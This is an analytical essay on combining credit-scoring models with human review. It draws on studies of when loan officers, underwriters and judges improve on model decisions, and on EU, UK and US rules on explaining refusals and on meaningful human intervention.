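Uncertainty can also determine who decides. Under selective prediction, the model decides when its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the underlying trade-off, between making errors and declining to answer, back to Chow in 1970. A newer method, learning to defer, also considers how good the person is. It refers a case with inputs $x$ when

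$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) > P(\text{model is right} \mid x)$$

According to *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), developers usually train the model with an extra possible answer that means "ask a person".

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case, and the system can distinguish cases only by their recorded inputs. Suppose the model decides 80% of cases correctly in a group of applicants with identical inputs. A quarter of the applicants have documents that explain their records. A reviewer would decide 95% of that quarter correctly and 70% of the rest, or about 76% overall. Because this is below the model's 80%, the system refers none of them, even the quarter that the reviewer would handle much better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a referral rule limited to recorded inputs can't in general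 avoid this loss. An appeal can avoid it because the applicant knows about the documents and can request a review.

Referred cases are often hard for people too. If the model is unsure because a file contains very little, the reviewer has no more information. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a person deciding a loan alone can't see the future any more than the model can. People from groups with sparse credit data would also face more manual reviews and longer waits. Partly for this reason, Sargeant and colleagues would rather show reviewers uncertain predictions with a yellow flag than withhold them, though they accept that the flag may not improve decisions.

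Withholding predictions has had mixed results in medicine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for simulated patients with respiratory failure. Hiding the AI's harmful predictions reduced their overall damage, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated.

Referral can make reviewers less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred a tenth of all images, they included between 38% and 48% of the images that showed a collapsed lung. Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort galaxy images that one of the methods had referred. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies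 when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were.

People with a lopsided set were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical ones, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. A loan reviewer who has just rejected 15 referred files in a row might be similarly inclined to approve the next. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that a referral rate does not show what happens to the referred cases, so a lender that publishes only that rate hides such errors.

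The lender could instead ask the reviewer for a missing fact and leave the calculation to a model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which combining an expert's fact with the machine's information in the best possible way is more accurate than leaving the case to either the expert or the machine. A reviewer would enter the dates of the woman's illness and get a new estimate. But the lender would need data on how illness relates to repayment, which it probably doesn't have.

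### Highlighting facts instead of recommending

A system could also withhold its estimate and only point the reviewer to particular facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this mathematically. In its model, an algorithm has the whole file and shows the reviewer a few facts from it, which can differ from person to person. The reviewer has to guess the rest. One advantage is that the reviewer can check the facts against the file, whereas a language model's summary may contain invented ones.

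However, the choice of facts also carries information that readers may miss. Suppose a file records whether an applicant has savings and whether they have a steady job, but the screen has room for only one of these facts. The algorithm shows the savings entry if the applicant has both or neither, and the job entry otherwise. A reader who sees "steady job" can work out that the applicant has no savings if they know this rule, but otherwise they learn only the favorable fact.

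Guo and Spiess call the first reader sophisticated and the second naive. They prove that a method of choosing facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers. In a simple case with unrelated yes-or-no facts, this means showing whatever is most unusual about the person, because a naive reader will assume that everything else is average.

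Showing more facts can make the reader's judgement worse. Suppose an applicant started a new job last month, but it was a promotion within the same firm. Someone who sees only the new job will overestimate the risk, so if there isn't room for both facts, it may be better to show neither. Guo and Spiess simulated naive readers using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss from wrong guesses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. This selection also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

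Lenders should treat this success with caution, because the algorithm picks facts that will bring the reader close to the answer it has calculated from the full record. If a lender used its credit model for that calculation, the highlighted facts would steer the reviewer towards the model's estimate and could make a wrong estimate more convincing. No real people took part in the exercise, so it can't show how reviewers would interpret the selected facts. The algorithm can also choose only from the file, so the reviewer would still have to ask the woman why she missed her payments.

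## Do people overrule models in the right cases?

Loan officers can improve on a model's recommendations, mostly when they know something about the borrower that the model doesn't. They tend to do worse when they have a target to meet, come from the same place as the borrower or face a rush of applications. The evidence comes from real lenders, but nearly all of it concerns approved loans.

### The missing outcomes

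A lender can track whether the loans its officers approve are repaid, but not whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so an officer who refuses too many people can appear careful.

Even for approvals, officers should be judged by whether the loans they added were worth making. Suppose a lender's cut-off is a 10% risk of default. A model gives 1,000 applicants a 14% risk, and officers approve 100 of them, of whom eight default. Those loans were worth making, because at an 8% default rate and the costs used earlier, each one earns the lender $100 on average. Only 4% of the lender's ordinary loans end in default, but the officers were choosing among riskier people, so the higher rate doesn't show that they chose badly.

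If the model's 14% is accurate, 132 of the other 900 applicants, or 14.7%, would have defaulted. The lender can't tell from its own records whether those 900 included another 100 people as safe as the ones the officers picked, or none.

An older result is ambiguous for the same reason. *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) found that loan officers often used their discretion, especially for existing customers of medium credit quality, and that the loans they approved this way performed no differently from other loans. Discretion may still have added something. If the bank's rules would have refused these borrowers as too risky, ordinary repayment is a good result, and it means either that the officers picked well or that the rules were too strict for all similar borrowers.

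### More freedom to depart from a score

Some overrides raise or lower the size of a loan instead of refusing it, so the lender still learns whether the borrower repays. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment in such a setting, with 428 companies that let their business customers pay later. These suppliers subscribe to Credit2B, a service whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. A supplier that cuts a customer's credit from $10,000 to $5,000 still finds out whether the customer pays on time.

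At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider on their screens for raising or lowering each recommended limit. The instructions told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half still saw a single fixed number and could also lend more or less than it, though some needed a manager's approval. Both groups could therefore depart from the model, and the experiment compares having more freedom to do so with having less.

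Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, shifting credit from some customers to others without changing their total lending. To test whether these shifts were good, Costello and colleagues held each customer's share of the supplier's credit at its December level in their analysis and tracked late payments for two months. A supplier does well on this measure if it gave more credit to customers who then paid more promptly than before, and less to customers who started paying late. Late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others.

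Nearly all of this improvement came from private companies without a Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. For listed companies, and for private ones with an account, the slider made no measurable difference. Costello and colleagues think the model already captures public information, including much that lenders once had to find out in person. Suppliers could add useful information only about customers with little public information. Some of what suppliers knew was informal. According to one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start.

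The slider made late payment worse among customers who bought from many suppliers, but this may not have been due to errors of judgement. The model predicted only late payment, so a supplier who also cared about sales had a reason to depart from it even when its prediction was right. A supplier competing for a customer might knowingly accept some late payment in return for sales. Orders did grow much faster among suppliers with the slider, though the reported difference in growth, 68%, is hard to reconcile with unchanged total lending.

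### Approving applicants the model refused

Officers at a Chinese lender had much more power over each decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model decided every application on its own. The company brought people back after regulators capped interest rates, which limited what it could charge risky borrowers, and competition pushed it to seek a broader range of customers.

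The model still processes every application, using more than 20,000 variables, and recommends whether to approve it and at what amount, interest rate and term. The system then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

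Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. Nobody knows what share of the model's refusals the officers reversed, because the company may not keep data on people it turned away. The officers rarely rejected anyone the model had approved.

On average, the officers lent more than the model recommended, for longer and at a lower interest rate. The company made an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have made 12,109 yuan by following the model. The officers' changes added an average profit of about 0.2% of the sum lent, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

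The estimate depends on assumptions about loans that were never made. In one of the paper's examples, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer raised the limit to 200,000 and cut the rate to 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit the customer would have borrowed half as much, for a profit of 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with the extra 2,442 yuan. But the model's limit would have covered the whole 100,000. If the customer had borrowed the same sum at the model's higher rate, the company would have made about 6,982 yuan, roughly 1,050 more than it did on the officer's terms.

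Chen and colleagues think it unrealistic that people would borrow the same amount whatever their limit, because customers with higher limits borrow more. That is reasonable in general, but officers may also give higher limits to customers who want to borrow more.

The treatment of applicants the model refused is a bigger problem. The calculation assumes that the company would otherwise have lent the money to somebody else, in the amount the model would have suggested and at the average interest rate on the previous month's loans. It also assumes that this other loan would have gone exactly as the real one did, so if the real borrower stops paying, the imaginary one does too. The calculation can therefore show whether officers chose better amounts and prices, but hardly whether they were right to approve people the model refused.

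In the officers' favour, the company rarely lost the money it had lent, although about 16% of the loans had a payment at least ten days late. It has strong means of recovering its money, such as contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates, and borrowers in China can't escape their debts through personal bankruptcy. A lender elsewhere might have lost much more on the same approvals.

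### What the officers knew

Comparing loans with each other is more informative than the average, because the same assumptions apply to all of them. Chen and colleagues used the officers' notes to see which loans involved soft information. They also measured conditions that might impair an officer's judgement. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, as a percentage of the amount lent. It also splits the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

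| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes are long | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
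| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Colleague who took the application works in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer decides at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
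| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

In this evidence, the notes that explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow are most like the woman's hospital papers. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of work on the family home, which was now finished. This explains the increase and gives a reason to think it won't continue. According to another note, a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within two months and the business to start bringing in cash. That explanation is weaker because it relies on the borrower's own forecast.

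The gains are small. On 100,000 yuan borrowed, a difference of 0.44% is 440 yuan. The information itself may not have caused them, because an officer who has already decided to lend a large sum may write a longer justification, and larger loans tend to produce larger profits. When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that customers would borrow the same sum under the model's limit wherever that limit allowed it, only two of the five kinds of soft information still made a clear difference. One of them was the explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow.

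Results were worse when people asked for documents that the model had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign of distrust in the model. But the applications themselves may have been unusual, and the link was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the other features. The finding still fits the override rule, because the model had already used the facts in those documents.

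### Complicated files

At a large American car lender, people did clearly worse than a machine. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied the lender after it introduced an automated system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters, the employees who decide on loans and their terms. The lender randomly assigned each of about two million applications to either the machine or a person, and these led to about 140,000 loans.

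The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters'. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and they were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. The company assigned applications at random, so the machine can't have done better merely by getting easier cases. But the figures are averages per loan, so they don't show whether the machine or the underwriters turned away more people who would have repaid.

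Underwriters did worse than the machine on difficult applications, even though one might expect experience and common sense to help them fill gaps in the record. According to the 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where officers did worst with borrowers who already had loans from other lenders.

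In the experiment with suppliers, by contrast, people helped most with the customers about whom least was known. Those suppliers traded with their customers and could learn things the model had no access to. The car lender bought its loans through some 4,000 dealerships, and its underwriters probably saw little beyond the application that the dealer sent. A person who reviews a complicated file without any extra facts has more to weigh but can't contribute information the model lacks. Chen and colleagues summarise a study by Liu (2022) of another Chinese lender, whose loan officers used less of the recorded information than a model did and gave too much weight to the most striking pieces.

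The two experiments also tested different things. Jansen and colleagues compared people with a machine that replaced them, whereas the suppliers started from a model's recommendation and adjusted it. People who are less accurate than a model can still be useful in adjusting its recommendations. The emergency doctors, for example, were less accurate than simple rules but knew things the rules left out.

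### Targets, bonuses and personal ties

An officer can judge risk perfectly and still overrule the model in the wrong cases, because the officer's own rewards may imply a different cut-off from the lender's. Suppose an officer earns a bonus $b$ for each approved loan and loses an amount $d$ if the borrower defaults. If $p$ is the probability of default, approving pays off for the officer whenever

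$$p < \frac{b}{d}$$

With a bonus of $50 and a penalty of $200, the officer's cut-off is 25%, while the lender's is 10%. On average, approving an applicant with a 20% risk earns the officer $10 and costs the lender $500. The two cut-offs would match if the penalty were ten times the bonus.

A large American bank tested something close to this in 2005. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, analysed more than 30,000 applications for small-business loans in New England, handled by more than 130 officers. The bank cut the fixed salaries of about half the officers by 20% and added a bonus, based half on the dollar value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. The others kept their fixed salaries. The bank assigned officers to groups according to which of two old personnel systems held their records.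 The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans the year before.

The officers with bonuses made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but applications did not increase in number or quality. The loans they approved looked no riskier on paper than before, but their default rate rose by 24%.

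Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had started to ignore bad news that wasn't in the recorded data. Officers at this bank interviewed every applicant, so they could notice a weak business behind a good credit score. They apparently acted on such impressions when they had fixed salaries, but relied on the score once they were paid bonuses. Whether a reviewer with unrecorded information is useful can therefore depend on what the employer pays for. The bonus scheme excluded officers if more than 5% of their approvals failed a later review, but this didn't prevent the rise in defaults.

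The bonuses also made it harder for the lender to predict defaults. A model based on the bank's earlier loans stopped working for these officers' loans, because many were larger than the loans used to build it. Bad decisions by people can make a model less reliable for whoever uses it next.

The American car lender's underwriters had a different incentive, to win business from competing lenders. Dealers often send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter has to offer attractive terms. The company required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could compete freely just below that limit, and Jansen and colleagues found that they favoured risky borrowers there. They also undercut the machine's interest rates by more just below the limit than just above it. After three years, the default rate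 just below the limit was eight percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'. The underwriters probably did worse there more because they wanted to win customers than because they couldn't recognise risk.

At the Chinese company, a large screen in the meeting room shows how many loans each officer has approved. Officers contributed less when their progress that day was slower than was typical the week before. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they added about 0.5% of the sum lent when they were keeping up and lost about 0.2% when they were behind. The comparison is fairly convincing because the system assigns applications at random, so officers who are behind can't choose easier ones.

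Random assignment also strengthens the result about home provinces, because officers couldn't choose applicants from their own province. A shared home province was associated with a loss of about 1% of the sum lent, the largest for any officer-related feature. This suggests that officers were too generous to these applicants, even though a shared origin could have given them useful local knowledge.

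On 1 July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. The effect of soft information about family support and business prospects then grew, and the losses associated with home provinces and remote areas shrank, as one would hope once officers had a reason to care about bad loans. But the pressure of falling behind became more harmful, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on volume. The new evaluation may not explain all of the improvement, because at around the same time the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers. No officers stayed on the old terms for comparison, either.

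### When the past stops being a guide

A lending model learns from the records of past borrowers, which can become misleading when the economy changes suddenly. *Models behaving badly*, in the Review of Finance, describes this weakness in online lenders that relied strictly on recorded data when the pandemic began in March 2020. Lenders that keep human underwriters might be partly protected, since a person can read the news and adjust the same day.

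*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tested this with American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. At the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the machine decided noticeably more applications above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below these scores are very similar, so a difference in how often they default probably comes from whether a person or the machine decided.

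Before the pandemic, machine-approved and human-approved loans near the thresholds did about equally well. The thresholds are at fairly high credit scores, where people also did about as well as the machine in the experiment at the other car lender. Khoei estimates that after the pandemic began, machine-approved loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-approved ones to default within a year, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

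The second figure, 14.3 percentage points, is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. It is large because the method scales up a small difference. During the pandemic period, passing a threshold made a machine decision only about 5.5 percentage points more likely, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to the few loans that got a machine decision because they passed. The 14.3-point gap therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 points between all the borrowers just above a threshold and all those just below.

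Khoei's comparison between companies gives more plausible numbers. The three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that relied on machines alone than at lenders that used both people and machines. Within the first year, the difference was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, and also larger among those with low incomes or large loans relative to the car's value. These companies differ in other ways, but both comparisons found a difference in the same direction.

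The underwriters seem to have protected their employers by being stricter. Their loans became smaller and shorter compared with the machine's, and they lent less relative to the value of the car. Khoei suggests that they realised that government relief had inflated many credit scores and that layoffs were coming in some industries. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the data include the terms of the loans and not the underwriters' reasons. The machine's loans also carried higher interest rates after the pandemic began, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

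Becoming stricter with everyone is a different skill from recognising which applicants a model has misjudged. A manager could do much the same by lowering the cut-off for acceptable risk after learning that the model understates it. Some careful borrowers presumably got a smaller loan than they could have repaid, or none, and nobody can tell from the records how many. The underwriters' advantage in avoiding defaults also shrank about two to three years into the pandemic, probably because lenders had retrained their models on newer data.

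### Judges

Courts are also missing some outcomes, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial can't learn whether that person would have returned to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that judges and parole boards use, mostly in the United States. They report that judges often override the scores and that there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. Introducing the scores has had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing.

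They describe the difference between the two predictions like this:

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

The machine's prediction $\hat{Y}_M$ depends only on recorded facts $X$, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction $\hat{Y}_H$ also depends on relevant unrecorded facts $U$ and on noise $\varepsilon$, meaning anything that influences the judge but carries little information about the defendant. An override helps if it comes from $U$ and does harm if it comes from $\varepsilon$.

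Judges may find it hard to separate relevant facts from noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of a relevant fact and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge sees remorse mainly through demeanour. A colleague can check a loan officer's note that a borrower's renovation is finished, but not a judge's impression that a defendant looked sorry. The judge would need to follow many such defendants to find out whether the impression is informative. Even when the US probation officers mentioned earlier wrote down their reasons, they often cited facts that their tool had already counted.

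A judge who overrides a model may agree with it that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend, but still impose a prison sentence as punishment or to deter others. Counting later arrests would make this look like a mistake, even though the judge wasn't trying to predict anything. The level of risk that justifies locking someone up is also a moral question, whereas lenders can at least derive a cut-off from the costs of each kind of error.

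Researchers can study how well judges predict in two ways, both imperfect. In an experiment, they can give people and a machine the same task, but the people lack the extra information that real judges have. In studies of real cases, the judges have that information, but researchers must estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the results of such comparisons are mixed.

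### Experience and time

There is little evidence that experienced staff are better at judging when to overrule a model. The officers in the Chinese company had all worked for other lenders, and their backgrounds were too similar for Chen and colleagues to compare. One officer said that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model", but the officers' mixed results make that confidence look excessive.

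At the American bank, longer-serving officers approved more applications and larger loans. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute this to these officers having less to fear for their careers, which wouldn't make them better judges of risk. Knowing a customer for longer didn't clearly help either. Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model for newer customers than for long-standing ones, and did about equally well with both. Suppliers told the researchers that they investigate customers thoroughly when they are new and the model has few past payments to learn from. So what an officer learns about a case may matter more than their years in the job.

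Finding things out takes time, and officers in the Chinese company contributed less between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans. They also contributed less just before and after holidays. Chen and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, but they didn't measure tiredness, and hurry alone might cause the same mistakes. After the July change, the loss at peak hours rose from nothing to 0.6% of the sum lent. Perhaps officers, who now had to worry about defaults, were trying to examine each case more closely in the same amount of time.

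The American bank's bonus scheme rewarded quick decisions directly, which gave officers a reason to skip the questions that might have revealed bad news.

Underwriters were also short of time when the pandemic made car lenders' models less reliable. Lenders that used both people and machines sent more applications to people, but the machines' share of loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei explains that the existing underwriters were already busy and that new ones need long training before their judgement is very useful. A lender that wants people to step in when its model fails would have to employ more underwriters than it seems to need while the model still works.

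## What must a rejected applicant be told, and what must a human review involve?

Many rejected loan applicants in Europe can now ask for an explanation and have a person review the decision. In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give their reasons but not to hear an appeal. Neither system requires the lender to show the applicant that the refusal was right.

The newest European right comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. When a credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", Article 18(8) lets the applicant ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give the lender their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect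 on the decision. A lender that refuses someone must also tell them without delay that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), the rules extend to very small loans and buy-now-pay-later purchases, but not to loans for buying property or loans above 100,000 euros.

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or what would justify a reversal. A review can overturn a mistaken refusal, but the article bars a lender from cancelling a loan on the grounds that it misjudged the borrower, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

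EU member states had to write the consumer credit directive into their own law by 20 November 2025, and most missed the deadline. In January 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 countries, which are listed in the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Commission gave 16 of them two more months before it might take them to court. The 16 included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, but not Germany or Austria. Austria's new law took effect on 20 November, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

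The new guarantees were not yet in force in Spain in early October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). The position in France is less clear. The consumer site La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) told readers on 22 November that they could already demand a human review. That could be true even though France was on the October list, since a country stays there until it has transposed the whole directive. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank, so without a national law, an applicant has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly throughout the EU.

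### When the rights apply

The GDPR covers fewer refusals than the directive. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

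Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives lenders a reason to involve an employee. In the German process that Züger and colleagues described, an analyst decides yellow-light cases largely independently, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover them. The directive does, because the assessment still involves automated processing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from Schufa. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor enough. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"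 on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have had to say. Whether Article 22 applies can therefore depend on how often the bank departs from the score.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions several later credit cases, including one from August 2026 in which a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes. The article also describes a Commission proposal from November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

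The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that they permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards apply when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A British lender can therefore routinely refuse loans automatically, but it must tell applicants about such decisions and let them respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result.

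Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, and the right applies even if an employee took the final decision. However, software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the act. Bank staff interviewed by Züger and colleagues were often wrong about which kind of software their own system was, so applicants can hardly be expected to know which kind was used in their case.

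An amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so the delay probably affects it in practice too.

American lenders have to give reasons for rejecting an applicant, whether a person or a model made the decision. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. It dates from the 1970s, when many lenders still judged applications by hand.

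### What the lender must explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this means the agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in terms she can understand (C-203/22). A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

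The court tied this duty to the right to contest, because people can't argue effectively against a decision they don't understand. It also ruled that a company that considers its method a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

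Some details are still unsettled. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidelines on explanations in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority wants explanations to let people check whether their data are accurate and lawfully used, and challenge the decision. The draft separates general explanations of how a process works from specific ones. For the woman with the hospital papers, a general explanation might list payment history and time in a job among the inputs. She would need a specific one to learn that her file records her as starting her job four months ago.

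Regulation B is much more specific about reasons. A lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repayment. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

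If both a score and a person contributed, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed:

- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused them, the reasons must be factors that the employee reviewed, even if the score had used them too.
- If the score fell in a grey band and an employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both.

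The second rule covers high-side overrides. A credit officer who refuses a customer because another firm in the same industry once defaulted would have to give that as the reason, which might make some officers reconsider. The third rule suits the yellow-light cases, where an applicant would otherwise not know whether to respond to the model's assessment or the analyst's.

The commentary leaves lenders some choice about which scored factors count as the main reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard on which more points mean a lower risk:

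| | The woman | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 points | 30 points | 45 points |
| Time in job | 10 points | 22 points | 24 points |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost 12 points for her time in the job and 10 for her payments, so her time in the job is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 14 points for her time in the job and 25 for her payments, so her payments are the main reason. Both answers comply with the regulation. In this example the lender would probably list both reasons, but if there were 20 factors and room to list only four, the choice of method could determine whether she is told about one of them.

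The wording can also be brief. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the lender had recorded four months of employment instead of four years, a notice that said only "length of employment" would still be accurate, and the woman might assume that the lender wanted five years.

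### What the reviewer must be able to do

European data protection authorities agreed in 2017 that human involvement removes a decision from Article 22 only if it is meaningful, which rules out approving every output without looking at it. Under their guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has tried to make this more practical. In its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the regulator complains that there are few court decisions to go on. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final guidance of July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those that aren't among the algorithm's inputs. This is sensible, because a person who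 sees only the inputs can seldom improve on a good model. It is also expensive, because a lender can't just show reviewers a score and two buttons but must give them time to find things out.

The authority's largest case so far, against Uber, didn't test any of this. In August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

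The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers, stresses in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part at all. The case therefore shows how costly it can be to have no reviewer, but it doesn't establish how good a reviewer must be. The authority also didn't have to decide how many of the drivers Uber had blocked by mistake.

An earlier Dutch case comes closer. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A lender that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore be ready to prove what they know and do.

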